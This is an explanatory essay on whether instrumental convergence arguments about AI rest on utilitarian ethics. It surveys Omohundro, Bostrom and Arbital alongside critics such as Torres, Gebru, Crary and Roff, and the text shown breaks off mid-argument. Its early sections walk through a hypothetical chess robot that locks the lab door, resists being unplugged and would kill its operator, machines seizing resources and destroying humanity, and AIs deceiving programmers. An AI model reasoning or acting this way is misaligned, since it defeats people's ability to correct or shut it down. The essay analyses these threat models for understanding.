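# The Charge That Instrumental Convergence Arguments Are Utilitarian

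## What does the instrumental convergence argument say, and what is utilitarianism?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (the things they pursue for their own sake) would have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence use the thesis to argue that a very capable machine could endanger people even if its designers gave it a goal that sounds harmless. Utilitarianism is a moral theory that says people ought to bring about the greatest total welfare. It is associated above all with the English philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill.

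Some critics think that the instrumental convergence argument grows out of utilitarianism. Its defenders think they are predicting how certain machines would behave, but the critics see in it the belief that value is a quantity and more of it is always better. A reviewer for the New Statesman (2025), discussing a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote that godlike AI had offered the young Yudkowsky a way to break the limits of "the Utilitarian Calculus". The philosopher Émile Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a group of seven ideologies, running from transhumanism to longtermism (the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority). In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) writes that an apparently coordinated effort by "TESCREAL folks" brought talk of extinction by AI into the mainstream.

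Both sides use words like "utility" and "consequentialist", but they often mean different things by them. So it helps to lay out the argument and the moral theory separately before comparing them.

### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. In a lecture on that paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he starts with a chess-playing robot because nobody expects a chess player to hurt anyone.

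Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system is built. In his account, the system chooses between actions by ranking their outcomes with a utility function, a concept from economics. The function gives each outcome a number according to how much the system prefers it. When the system is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to end up working roughly like this because the alternatives waste resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste resources driving in circles without ending up anywhere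 it likes better.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the fullest version of the example. The robot has a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. When nervous onlookers ask whether it is safe, the roboticist gives the usual answer that it can always be unplugged. But an unplugged robot wins no games. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it stays on, and puts the chance that someone will unplug it at one half. Doing nothing then has an expected value of 5,000 wins. Suppose it could instead lock the laboratory door, which would take enough time to lose it ten wins but would cut the chance of unplugging to one tenth. Locking the door has an expected value of nine tenths of 9,990, or 8,991 wins, so the robot locks it.

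If the roboticist keeps trying to switch the robot off, the same calculation favours stopping the roboticist permanently, even though the robot has no grudge and no fear of death. Its utility function counts wins and assigns no penalty to killing, so killing lowers its utility only through any games it loses in the process. An article in Scientific American makes the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee. Having any purpose at all leads the robot to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

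The same reasoning would lead the robot to acquire resources. It could run its algorithms better on more computers, and money would buy chess books and tutoring. Breaking into other machines and robbing banks therefore become useful steps towards winning at chess. The robot would also resist an engineer who tried to make it care about checkers as well, because it would judge the change by its present goal, and a robot that cares about both games will play less chess. It would have reason to copy itself, so that the loss of any one machine mattered less. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and sorts them into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

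Omohundro says that a system will act on each of these drives unless something explicitly contradicts it. For example, a chess robot would leave the roboticist alone if its utility function also penalized harm to people heavily enough. He advises building machines with cooperative goals and constraining them with laws and enforcement, much as societies already do with dangerous people.

### Bostrom's two theses

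The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, turned the example into a pair of general claims. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls one of them the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human and have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach or maximizing the number of paperclips. The paperclip maximizer has since become the stock example. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not follow that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

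Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that we can predict some of what an unfamiliar machine would do, even if goals can vary so freely. He writes that certain means would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

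Modest goals offer less protection than they appear to. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can, after making them, keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check helps less than the one before, but the machine will keep checking as long as it has nothing better to do and loses nothing it values by using resources. Bostrom's last example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more decimals, but it would destroy humanity if it came to expect more decimals from doing so.

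Bostrom also qualifies the thesis. An agent whose technology uses a lot of resources may not benefit from expanding, and one surrounded by equally powerful rivals faces strategic problems that he says nobody yet fully understands. In some cases, an agent would want to change its own goals, for instance to make a promise that others can trust. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he points out that most people file their tax returns without anyone supposing they have a drive to do it.

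Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), gives a more formal version in its article *Instrumental convergence*. Let U be an agent's utility function, π a policy (a way of choosing actions), and E[U | π] the expected utility of following that policy. The agent follows whichever policy makes E[U | π] largest. Let X be a class of policies, such as all those that involve acquiring more resources. X is convergent if, for most utility functions U, the best policy is in X. As a rough test of "most", the article uses the computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable utility functions, and requires that at least 90 per cent of them lead to X.

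This test bears on the charge of utilitarianism because its goals are whatever short programs happen to encode, and hardly any of those would concern anyone's welfare. The article's example goals are paperclips, diamonds, a single button that stays pressed, and a flourishing civilization of happy beings. All four require matter and energy. The last is fairly close to what a utilitarian would want, so the prediction does cover a machine with a utilitarian goal, but it does so because that goal requires matter and energy, as the other three do.

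### The parts of utilitarianism

Utilitarianism is a more specific doctrine than everyday use of the word suggests. In *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams divide it into a claim about right action, a claim about what is good, and a rule for adding up the good. Many later writers have followed this division.

The claim about action is consequentialism, which holds that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. A consequentialist judges a broken promise by what the breach will lead to, and gives the promise no weight of its own. Welfarism is the claim that consequences are good or bad only because of the welfare of the individuals in them. Beauty, knowledge and freedom therefore count only when they make lives go better. Utilitarians then take the simple sum of everyone's welfare, so a unit of welfare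 has the same weight whether it goes to a king, a stranger or the person making the decision. *Introduction to Utilitarianism*, an online textbook sympathetic to the theory, lists this impartiality as a separate element.

Suppose one policy would give Ann and Ben five units of welfare each, and another would give Ann twelve and Ben none. A utilitarian picks the second because its total is twelve rather than ten, and would still pick it if Ann and Ben changed places. Many people find this chilling. The critics Sen and Williams complained that individuals matter in such a theory no more than individual petrol tanks do in an analysis of national petrol consumption. This reputation is a large part of why "utilitarian" can work as an accusation.

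One can accept some parts of utilitarianism and reject others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism more finely, into eleven claims, and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent. It also mentions a deliberately absurd theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. One can call that theory consequentialist because it judges acts only by their consequences, but it isn't utilitarian because it ignores welfare.

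The chess robot's utility function leaves out welfare, since it counts games won and not the opponents' enjoyment of them. It also leaves out equal weight, since a person's welfare matters to the robot's choices only where it affects the chess. Only the consequentialist part of utilitarianism resembles anything in the example, because the robot, like a utilitarian, would keep a promise only for the consequences of keeping it. But consequentialism is a theory of which acts are right, and Omohundro never suggests that the robot acts rightly; he likens it to a sociopath. Bostrom's theses don't contain any of the three parts as a moral claim either.

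Some philosophers still object that the step from "this would serve the agent's goal" to "the agent has reason to do it" assumes a contestable view of reasons. This objection is different from the charge that Omohundro and Bostrom took welfare, or the adding up of welfare, as a premise, and it needs a separate answer.

### Predicting and prescribing

Much of the dispute comes from confusing three claims: that a machine of this kind would seize resources, that it would be right to do so, and that we ought to prevent it.

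The convergence argument proper includes only a conditional claim about what a capable machine with a given goal would do if somebody built one. Arbital states explicitly that this is not a forecast of what any laboratory will build. It also states, "Claims about instrumental convergence are not ethical claims." Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* similarly describes that thesis as a statement about which minds are possible, and adds that calling a paperclip maximizer possible says nothing in favour of paperclips or against people. Bostrom grants that it can matter whether a machine's behaviour would be morally justifiable, but sets the question aside because a machine could fail every moral test and still be very powerful.

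These disclaimers are weak evidence by themselves, because authors can misdescribe their own work. But a person can consistently accept either statement without the other. Nearly everyone who predicts the seizure thinks it would be a catastrophe, while a utilitarian might think a machine would be right to take over the world's resources if it filled the world with happier beings than us, yet doubt that any machine will ever try. Prediction alone also can't establish that we ought to prevent anything. As David Hume observed in the eighteenth century, a conclusion about what ought to be needs an "ought" among its premises. Here that premise might be "it would be terrible if a machine killed us", which people of nearly any moral outlook accept.

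Proponents have sometimes phrased the argument in ways that invite confusion. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you cannot play once somebody has turned you off, then "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He concludes that chess robots should be self-protective. The "should" depends on the goal, as it does in "if you want to poison someone undetected, you should avoid arsenic", which a person can say without endorsing poisoning. Out of context, though, Omohundro's wording sounds like a recommendation. He also tends to move quickly from predicting what machines would do to advising people how to build them, and a listener could easily miss the shift.

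### Words with two uses

"Utility" causes the most trouble because utilitarianism takes its name from it. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, separates two meanings that economists themselves mix up. One is a person's good or wellbeing, and the other is the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, whatever those preferences are. Omohundro's robot has utility in the second sense, but we can't infer from this whether its life goes well, or whether it has a life that could go well. The economist David Friedman writes in *The Ambiguity of "Utility"* that Bentham's utility bears on how you should act, while an economist's utility function describes how you will act.

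When alignment writers call a paperclip maximizer rational, they are judging how well it plans, not whether its goals are sensible. Some philosophers think a fully rational agent must also want sensible things. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that. By "intelligence" he means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Parfit's man could have plenty of that skill and still schedule an agonizing operation for next Tuesday.

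Alignment writers apply the word "consequentialist" to machines, while philosophers apply it to moral theories. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines the machine sense as choosing an action because one forecasts that it will lead to an outcome one prefers. To infer that a paperclip maximizer would improve its own mind, for example, one has to assume that it can forecast the results of doing so and of not doing so, that it forecasts more paperclips if it does, that it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, and that it acts on the ranking. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist in this sense, though only within the game. So is a person who goes to the airport in order to get to Oxford. That person could be a strict follower of Immanuel Kant, who held that lying is wrong whatever good might come of it, and still plan the journey this way. "Outcome-directed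 planning" is a less misleading name for this capacity.

Alignment writers do not treat outcome-directed planning as an ideal for machines, either. Arbital attributes many of the behaviours that worry its contributors, such as resisting shutdown and deceiving programmers, to this kind of planning combined with enough knowledge of the world. It also discusses proposals for limiting such planning, including systems that only answer questions or only imitate a human. The practical difficulty, according to Arbital, is that the ability to work out how to reach a result is also most of what would make an advanced machine useful.

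## What do the critics claim?

Someone who calls the instrumental convergence argument utilitarian could be making any of three claims. The first is that the argument's prediction about machines contains utilitarian ethics. The second is that the danger would deserve more attention than poverty or climate change only if we valued outcomes as utilitarians do. The third is that utilitarians came up with the argument and fund its spread, and that this gives everyone else a reason to distrust it.

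Any one of these claims could be true without the others. Suppose a temperance society pays for research which finds that heavy drinking causes liver disease. One critic might complain that the researchers counted drunkenness itself as a disease, so the finding partly reflects the society's morals. Another might accept the finding but argue that liver disease should come ahead of malaria only if one already thinks drinking is especially wicked. A third might say that nobody should take medical advice from a temperance society. Repeating the laboratory work would help settle whether the finding is sound, but not whether malaria matters more.

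Critics of AI risk arguments often make more than one of these claims at once and don't always develop them fully. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the press sometimes covers such criticism extensively, but that hardly any scholarly publications build a systematic case against the worries of people like Bostrom. Much of the evidence for the critics' views therefore comes from magazine articles, talks and position papers, which leave little room for distinctions.

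### The claim about the argument

In the New Statesman review *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) comes close to saying that the feared machine is itself a utilitarian. Watkins describes Yudkowsky's imagined AI as a worldly god that wants to turn matter into "infinite paperclips or the like". The book under review includes a story about an AI called Sable, which reduces the human population with a series of engineered pandemics. Watkins writes that however inhuman Yudkowsky tries to make Sable, it still wants to go on existing and to "maximise utility as it understands it".

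Watkins finds a similar outlook in Yudkowsky's early work, where the hope was that 10^87 digital minds might one day live around a star, and preventing that future seemed like killing them. Watkins thinks Yudkowsky valued life mainly as "a means of keeping score". The review does not explicitly connect the two passages, but together they suggest the serious objection that Yudkowsky values things by quantity and has projected this habit onto the machine. Watkins contrasts Sable with the God of the French philosopher Simone Weil, who withdraws from the world to leave room for it, and with the AIs in the film *Her*, who eventually leave people alone. If a great intelligence could as easily withdraw as expand, the prediction that it would expand may reflect the person predicting more than the machine. Still, the words "as it understands it" are an important qualification, since the machine may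 understand utility as paperclips.

*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) claims that an AI that learns from rewards will reason by "an act utilitarian morality".

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who devised the TESCREAL label with Torres, has said something that sounds like the same claim. In a public conversation with Torres, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru remarked that "utilitarian maximizing" of some sort of utility runs through all seven ideologies. Torres agreed, and described the idea as multiplying whatever we value, whether happiness or jazz concerts. This is a looser sense of "utilitarian" than Sen and Williams's. Wanting as many jazz concerts as possible, whether or not anyone enjoys them, is closer to the theory about goats in Texas than to Bentham's view. In the looser sense, though, a paperclip maximizer would count as utilitarian.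 Gebru and Torres were talking about people, and neither applied the description to machines, but a listener could easily do so, and some of the popular charge may have started this way.

Torres objects to the convergence argument on quite different grounds. *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres's 2023 article in Truthdig, reports the argument correctly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Torres had once found the argument somewhat convincing, but came to think that nobody had explained how a machine could actually kill everyone. Torres finds the scenarios that Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed hardly convincing. Bostrom imagined tiny factories that release nerve gas all over the world at the same moment, and Yudkowsky imagined artificial bacteria that multiply in the air, hide in people's bloodstreams and kill everybody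 at once.

Torres expects defenders to reply that a superintelligence would have technology as baffling to us as an aeroplane would be to a Neanderthal, so our failure to picture how it would kill us proves little. Torres answers that if we are to reason about magic, anything might happen, including nothing bad. Torres adds that the defenders' arguments that a machine would want to kill us also use human concepts, which might fail for a mind so unlike ours. This last objection does bear on instrumental convergence, but it concerns how far anyone can predict such a mind and does not depend on utilitarianism.

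The moral philosopher Alice Crary (2026) raises another doubt of this kind in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk given that April. Crary sees no clear reason to expect large language models to become agents. On Crary's account, an agent can step back from an impulse to act and ask whether it should. The convergence argument requires only outcome-directed planning, which is much less demanding, and language models already carry out long software tasks whether or not they can reflect in this way. If Crary were right that the machines will lack the necessary agency, the danger would be smaller. Here too, the objection is about what machines can do and makes no mention of welfare.

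### The claim about priority

Torres's 2023 article also distinguishes two senses of "existential risk". In the colloquial sense, it means human extinction. In what Torres calls the canonical sense, it means anything that would prevent humanity from fulfilling its long-term potential. Torres says that people in the TESCREAL movement take this potential to be creating superior "posthumans", colonizing the universe and running computer simulations full of trillions of happy digital people.

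Torres writes in Truthdig that "of course you should" care about existential risk from AI in the colloquial sense, because you, your family and your friends would all die. Torres therefore doesn't think one has to be a utilitarian to fear extinction. But Torres objects that many of the people raising the alarm use the same phrase for a different loss, that of a utopia with 10^58 digital people. Torres suspects that most of us would not see a moral catastrophe in those people never coming into existence. Torres also thinks that pursuing this utopia harms people now, and mentions an OpenAI contractor that paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sort through descriptions of violence and abuse.

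In a companion article for Truthdig, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls longtermism a major reason for the alarm about AI. In Torres's account, longtermists believe that the deaths of eight billion living people in an AI catastrophe would be bad, but that it would be far worse for trillions of future people never to be born.

Torres relies mainly on Yudkowsky's answer to the question of how many people may die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky wrote that enough people should survive to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply, since there would then still be a chance "of reaching the stars someday". Elsewhere he had argued for risking nuclear war to stop the technology. Preferring war to AGI doesn't by itself require counting future people. Torres cites an estimate that three billion people would survive a war between the United States and Russia.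 That is better than no survivors, even if we count only people alive today. But Yudkowsky's mention of the stars does support Torres's view that he was also thinking about the far future.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the case more systematically while working at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers, and that this approach rests on three beliefs. Transhumanists believe in using technology to move beyond the human condition. Total utilitarians welcome additional happy people because each one adds to total wellbeing. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very long run.

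The effect is clearest in the definition of existential risk. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a nuclear war that soon kills everybody in the same category as a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without much new technology. Many of us would call the second future a success. It looks like a disaster only when compared with the enormous amount of posthuman happiness that might have existed instead. Cremer and Kemp say that people are "containers" of value on this view, a criticism close to the older complaint about petrol tanks.

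Newer definitions use more neutral terms, such as the loss of humanity's "potential" or of a large part of the future's expected value. Cremer and Kemp don't think this solves the problem, because we can't identify threats to our potential without first deciding which futures are worth having. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what it wants, but somebody has to decide what counts as safe before that reflection begins. People who hope to transcend human biology may consider slower technological progress dangerous, while others may fear faster progress.

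Cremer and Kemp find the same problem in Ord's advice about AI. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk in the next hundred years, yet he recommended research on making advanced AI safe, not a delay or halt to its development. Cremer and Kemp suspect he wanted the technology for the future it might bring. If so, utilitarian and transhumanist values influenced his response to the risk, even if they had no part in his belief that it exists. This criticism does not apply to everyone who fears AI, since Yudkowsky wants development to stop.

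Cremer and Kemp also concede that there is a strong case that many moral theories should be concerned about extinction, whether because of the suffering involved or because humanity has value in itself. But they find the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism weak. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), the later version of their text, they again recommend studying the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They want researchers with other values to be able to study extinction too.

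### Multiplying by the future

Critics often say that AI risk gets priority because of expected-value reasoning, which is the chess robot's calculation with lives in place of wins. They worry that once possible future people are counted, no amount of work on malaria or poverty could compete. To use invented numbers, suppose one project would certainly save 10,000 lives, and another would remove a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills all eight billion of us. Counting only people alive today, the AI project saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so the other project is better. If we also count the 10^58 people who might exist in the future, the AI project saves about 10^52 lives in expectation.

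Torres objects that one could justify almost anything this way. In the 2023 Truthdig article, Torres imagines being told that the universe will explode the next time you sneeze. The warning is absurd, but you can't be completely certain that it's false, and the loss would be so large that the calculation implies you should never sneeze. People in the movement know a version of this problem as "Pascal's mugging", in which a mugger threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you hand over five dollars, and the same kind of calculation implies you should pay.

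This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks the chance of disaster is tiny and relies on the size of the future to make up for it. At the event Truthdig organized, Gebru recalled meeting someone more than ten years earlier who argued that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important thing to work on, because there would be so many people in the future. The objection does not apply to people such as Yudkowsky, who thinks AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone and so has no need to multiply a tiny probability by a huge number.

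*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a position paper published by AlgorithmWatch, which advocates for AI accountability, takes the criticism of the arithmetic further by distinguishing two meanings of probability. The probability that a coin lands heads reflects the results of many tosses, while the probability that AI will reach human level by 2030 comes from asking experts about something that has never happened. Using both kinds in the same formula makes the experts' guesses look like measurements.

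They also suspect that the method favours dangers with a simple story behind them. In their example, violations of human rights lead to the decay of democracy, which leaves a society unable to deal with any existential threat. They find this about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, but it has many more steps, which makes it harder to model, and they say that longtermists pay it far less attention. Loi and colleagues admit that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is.

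The phrase "utilitarian dominance" comes from the paper's discussion of neutrality. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so a framework that starts from extinction looks acceptable to people of any moral outlook. But the framework then compares everything by expected value, and some moral considerations don't fit that comparison. Someone who believes in basic rights may hold that benefiting others, however many, can't make up for violating one person's rights. Kant's idea of moral worth, as the paper reads it, is likewise not a quantity that grows with the number of people. The framework can include such considerations only by turning them into numbers, which trillions of future lives then outweigh. On this account, the choice of method makes utilitarianism prevail without anyone having to argue for it.

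Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues accept that future individuals matter and that we should take steps to leave them a decent world. They also say that the features they criticize are not essential to caring about the future. They object to a procedure that, in their view, guarantees in advance that present harms will get lower priority.

Crary rejects the procedure more fundamentally. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary 2023) says that longtermists share a consequentialist core with effective altruists, who try to find out how money and effort can do the most good. Crary also finds that longtermists tend to equate value with wellbeing, and in the 2026 talk she says that their arguments therefore "count as utilitarian doctrines". Her objection would apply even if they had added up the wellbeing correctly, because she denies that anyone can see what matters from a detached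 "point of view of the universe", from which the wellbeing of a person alive now and that of a digital mind in a billion years would be amounts of the same thing.

Crary thinks such an observer mainly misses injustice. Members of anti-racist and Indigenous movements object to what particular institutions did to particular people and to the failure to make amends, as well as to a shortage of wellbeing. We can't understand those wrongs without knowing their history, which the detached method leaves out. Crary thinks the same flaw undermines the debate over whether creating additional happy people makes the world better. Longtermists say it does and others say it is morally neutral, but she thinks the abstract question has no coherent answer.

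Crary's main example is climate change. Longtermists ask whether warming would lead to extinction or "only" kill billions, and they treat the second outcome as less urgent because survivors could rebuild. Crary replies that people are already dying and losing their homes, and that racialized and Indigenous groups suffer far more than others. She sees no good reason why "a deviant robot takeover" should take priority.

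Crary's objection, if correct, would also apply to utilitarians who care nothing about AI. She mentions Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who inspired effective altruism, as someone who plays down existential risk and wants more attention to present suffering. His example shows that a person can be a utilitarian without prioritizing the prevention of extinction. Crary thinks Singer's alternative also fails, because he keeps the same detached method.

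Torres and Crary both worry about what people might do in the name of a future that seems almost infinitely valuable. Torres spent years in the longtermist movement and, in the conversation that Truthdig published, gave the history of utopian violence as one reason for leaving, since many violent movements combined a vision of paradise with the belief that the end justifies the means. Crary grants that not all longtermists contemplate extreme measures and that some actively oppose them, but she finds little in their reasoning to rule such measures out.

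### The claim about people

The best-known attack on the people behind AI safety is *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper by Gebru and Torres published in First Monday in 2024. They set out to discover why companies are racing to build AGI. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they drew on the writings of leading figures, reporting about money and connections between organizations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI have their roots in "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition", as DAIR, Gebru's research institute, puts it on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

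According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres attribute four common features to the seven ideologies. The ideologies share ancestors in the eugenics movement and have many members in common. They promise either paradise or apocalypse. Their communities show the same discriminatory attitudes as the early eugenicists, including a preoccupation with IQ. And they have great influence, thanks to billionaires who have contributed tens of billions of dollars. Utilitarianism is not one of the four features, so Gebru and Torres would have much the same case against AGI's promoters even if all those promoters rejected it.

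Gebru and Torres also make an argument about safety that doesn't depend on the history of anyone's ideas. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device because they know what it should do. Nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres think a "safe AGI" is a contradiction in engineering terms. They conclude that companies that call AGI a safety project are using the word "safety" to avoid responsibility for the harm they already do. Someone could accept all of this and still think that Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off.

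Other critics ask who benefits from the fear of a machine takeover. In the Truthdig conversation with Torres, Gebru called the movement a secular religion that suits the rich very well, because it tells billionaires they are needed to save humanity without asking them to give money to people who are poor now or to treat their workers better. Loi and colleagues add that companies lose nothing by worrying about superintelligence. If the machine stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it doesn't, everyone is dead and profits no longer matter. This might explain why a company would rather discuss extinction than working conditions, but it explains Yudkowsky less well, since the halt he demands would end the business.

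The critics also point to the funding of work on AI risk. Cremer and Kemp found that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy, funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. Crary says that in 2021 the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin gave $650 million to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks. Loi and colleagues describe a route from funding to policy, in which an Open Philanthropy programme placed a fellow in 2022 with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

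Crary's 2026 talk also challenges the usual history of these ideas, in which Singer's utilitarian writing on poverty inspired effective altruism and some effective altruists later turned to the far future and to AI. Crary argues that the interest in AI came first. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were on a transhumanist email list long before effective altruism existed. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a post in 2007, four years before Ord and William MacAskill gave their movement that name, and Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. Crary infers that academic philosophers gave Silicon Valley's ideas a respectable form.

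In the Truthdig conversation, Torres similarly says that Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms and added explicitly utilitarian considerations a year later, around the time he wrote "Astronomical Waste". If Crary and Torres have the order right, people were fascinated by superhuman machines before the utilitarian case for caring about them appeared, which counts somewhat against the idea that the fear of AI grew out of utilitarianism.

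In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman makes a stronger accusation of concealment, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Gleiberman argues that the movement's leaders and funders made transhumanism acceptable by presenting it as humanitarian work, and that an important part of the strategy was to talk less about the wonders of technology and more about preventing disasters from AI and biotechnology. Here again, the alleged hidden ideology is transhumanism, and utilitarianism is secondary at most.

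The accusation is still current. In May 2026, Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* reported that Torres had linked the TESCREAL ideologies to all the leading AI companies in a forthcoming encyclopedia entry. In that entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres presents the framework as a way to criticize the root causes of the race to AGI rather than its effects on society. *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, restates Gebru and Torres's history and adds that the "humanity" in these ideologies' visions does not really include Black and other marginalized people. By contrast, Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label tells us anything.

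*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, reports that some of the ethicists think the influence of these ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment research. Some critics are more careful. Cremer and Kemp say the unpopularity of the techno-utopian outlook shows that relying on that outlook alone is risky, but not whether it is right or wrong. Crary writes that her objections are not fundamentally about longtermism's origin among white men at an elite university.

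A modest version of the claim is hard to dismiss. Rich people can pay for institutes, fellowships and publicity, so an idea they like may become prominent whether or not it is any good. Crary makes this point when she says that money doesn't reliably indicate good ideas. This gives readers reason to reconsider if they took AI risk seriously mainly because so many professors and politicians talk about it, but not if they worked through Omohundro's example and found it convincing.

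### Which critics make which claim

The table sorts the main texts by what they assert, whether or not the assertion is correct.

| Text | The argument contains utilitarian ethics | The priority depends on utilitarian values | The people and funders make it suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper, as Jaiswal summarizes it | No | Not directly | Yes, mainly because of eugenics |
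| Torres on extinction, in Truthdig | No, but doubts the prediction | Yes, for the canonical sense | Yes |
| Torres on the acronym, in Truthdig | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cremer and Kemp | No | Yes, for strong longtermism | Partly |
| Crary, 2023 article | No | Yes | Partly |
| Crary, 2026 talk | No, but doubts that the machines will be agents | Yes | Yes |
| Loi and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly |
| Watkins | Nearly | Partly | Yes |

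None of the eight critics clearly says that the convergence argument has a utilitarian premise. Watkins comes closest, in half a sentence. *Expected Utilitarianism* states the charge plainly, but about machines that learn from rewards, not about Omohundro's or Bostrom's reasoning. Most of the critics hardly discuss why a machine would seek resources or resist being switched off.

Cremer and Kemp ask why a billion peaceful years without new technology should count as a catastrophe, while AlgorithmWatch objects to how people weigh rights against probabilities. Defenders of the instrumental convergence argument often point out that a utility function need not measure welfare and that a paperclip maximizer is not a utilitarian. These critics could agree, because neither objection depends on denying those points.

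But the critics can also miss their target. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the reasoning about machines directly and notes what follows for longtermism if that reasoning fails. Longtermists often argue that we should concentrate on existential risks, and many name AI as the largest one this century. If the arguments for that risk are weak, then so is part of the case for putting the far future ahead of poverty, global health and climate change. But refuting longtermism would not undermine the reasoning about machines, because the chess robot would still have the same reason to lock the door.

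## Does maximizing utility or reward make a machine a utilitarian?

Heather Roff, who was an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, has made the most explicit published claim that maximizing utility or reward makes a machine a utilitarian. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, she argues that a machine trained by reinforcement learning is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian". A hedonist thinks welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. An act utilitarian judges each act by whether it produces more welfare than any other available act. If Roff is right, engineers build a disputed moral theory into their machines whenever they use reinforcement learning, even if they reject that theory.

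In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, the reward, for what it did. The reward comes from a person or from a computer program. Developers train most modern AI agents this way, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and the training adjusts the system so that it can expect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let r₀ be the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training then pushes up the expected value of

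r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 now, 9 at the next step and 8.1 at the one after. The value of a situation is the discounted reward the system can expect from then on. A chess program might get a reward of 1 for winning and nothing for any earlier move, so a strong position in the middle of the game has high value even though it brings no reward yet.

### Roff's argument

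Roff matches the parts of this set-up to the parts of utilitarianism. Reward corresponds to pleasure. Anyone who pursues the good needs some sign of it other than the word "good", or the definition is circular. Utilitarians use pleasure and pain, and the learner uses its reward. Value corresponds to expected happiness, because the learner's values are only predictions of reward, and a utilitarian cares about an act for the happiness it will probably produce. The instruction to maximize reward corresponds to the utilitarian rule that the right act is the one that maximizes utility.

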